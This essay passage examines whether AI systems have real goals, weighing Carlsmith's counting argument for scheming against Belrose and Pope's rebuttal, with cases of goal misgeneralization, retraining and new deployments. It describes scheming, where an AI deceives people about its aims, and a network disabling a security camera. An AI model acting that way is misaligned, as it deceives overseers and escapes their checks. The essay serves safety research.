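The status of goals was disputed in a debate about scheming, in which an AI system deceives people into thinking it shares their aims. In a report, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses a counting argument for expecting scheming. The argument is that a schemer could have many different goals, while a system that is not a schemer must have benign ones, so there are more possible schemers and training seems more likely to produce one.

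Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly criticise the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when we know of no reason to favour any of them. They also criticise goal realism, roughly the view that a goal is a distinct thing inside a system and not just a pattern in what the system does.

Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism is a fallback, so anyone who already rejects the principle of indifference can ignore it. But the philosopher Michael Huemer has defended a restricted version of the principle, which applies only to the possibilities that explain the rest. If goals are internal causes that explain behaviour, they might be the right things to count, and the counting argument could still work. Denying goal realism rules this out by denying that goals are such causes.

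Critics of the post disagreed about this point. One thought it was probably mostly true of language models but false of humans, and that a better counting argument would begin with general-purpose search, a procedure that can work towards any goal it is given. Training might favour such a procedure for the same reason it favours other compact solutions. Another reply was that Carlsmith's report also contains arguments about the path training takes, which don't involve counting possible outcomes.

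Ties between explanations give some support to Belrose and Pope. If "cheese", "any yellow food" and "whatever satisfies hunger" can all describe one mechanism, the number of goals we count depends partly on how finely we describe them. Counting whole patterns of behaviour would avoid this, but we would still need a reason to treat the patterns as equally likely.

However, training could still be unsafe even if goal realism is false. Langosco and colleagues' agents ran past the coin to the end of the level, whether or not anything inside them counts as a goal. Goal realism may also be true of some networks and false of others. It would fit a network that has a general-purpose search procedure and a separate, replaceable target. It fits the cheese-seeking network only partly, because editing the activations that tracked the cheese redirected the network less reliably than moving the cheese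 did.

### No fact, so no danger?

Concluding that a network's goal is indeterminate doesn't make the network safer or more dangerous. Giving a network an input is an intervention, because it sets the input units, so explanations that agree on every intervention also agree on what the network will do with every input. For example, all the tied explanations correctly predict whether the network would disable a security camera whenever it had the chance.

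The same reasoning doesn't apply to how people ought to treat a network. Friedman and Duede say that research on language models' mental states should help to answer several questions, including what we owe the models, if anything. On some theories, a being's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it wants. If two explanations predict the same actions but attribute different desires to a system, they may have different implications for whether an outcome is good for it, and the system's behavior won't show which explanation is right.

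It also does not apply to rivals of Dennett's kind, which predict different actions. Brown and Jones both make money because they are right on average, but safety can depend on one rare act. Two accounts of an AI system's goals that each predict 99.9% of its decisions will each be wrong about 1,000 times in a million. If an account treats a harmful act as noise, its overall accuracy offers no protection against that act. It is then better to study the mechanism than to argue over which account describes the system's real goals.

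#### Tests that nobody has run

Most tied explanations of real networks are tied only on the tests run so far, so they may still differ on whether the network would do something harmful. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, notes that controlling an AI's motivations requires them to carry over from safe inputs to dangerous ones on the first attempt that matters. An explanation that predicts good behavior everywhere may fit the safe tests no better than one that predicts it only when the stakes are low.

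Developers could apply the rule for goals to actions, and rely on good behaviour only if every explanation that still fits the evidence predicts it. Unless they restrict which explanations count, no system would pass, because someone can always invent an explanation that fits every past test and predicts disaster in the next one. Anyone making a safety claim therefore has to state which explanations they exclude and why. This applies even when there is a residual tie, because knowing that the tied explanations all predict the same action does not tell developers what that action is. They still have to work it out or observe it.

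#### Retraining

Two explanations that agree on every intervention agree only about the network with its present weights, and further training changes those weights. Suppose developers retrain the yellow-seeking agent on white cheese. Someone who thinks it wanted cheese all along may expect training to correct its idea of what cheese looks like. Someone who thinks it wanted yellow things may expect it to acquire a new goal and keep some of its attraction to yellow. Their expectations differ because of their assumptions about training, since they agreed about the original mechanism.

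Developers can test these assumptions by retraining a copy and offering it both white cheese and a yellow sponge. The result would show which description was the better guide to the effects of training, but it would not prove which goal the original agent had, because the retrained copy is a different network. Developers who plan to keep updating a system have a practical reason to care which description is the better guide, even if they believe there was no fact about the original goal. They also need to repeat their safety tests after each update, because explanations that were tied before the update may no longer be tied.

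#### New surroundings

A network can also become dangerous without any change to its weights. Its output for each input stays the same, but new surroundings can change which inputs it receives and what effects its outputs have. If someone moves the yellow-seeking agent to a warehouse where yellow labels mark toxic chemicals, every explanation in the tied set correctly predicts that it will head for the chemicals. A manager who remembers only that the agent "wants cheese" will not expect this, because that summary leaves out the agent's attraction to yellow.

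Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, with other agents present, instead of trying to identify their goals first. This would reveal the attraction to yellow labels if the simulated warehouse contained such labels. They acknowledge that a simulation is informative only to the extent that it resembles real conditions. They also acknowledge that how people use AI agents keeps changing, so developers would have to predict future uses to simulate them.
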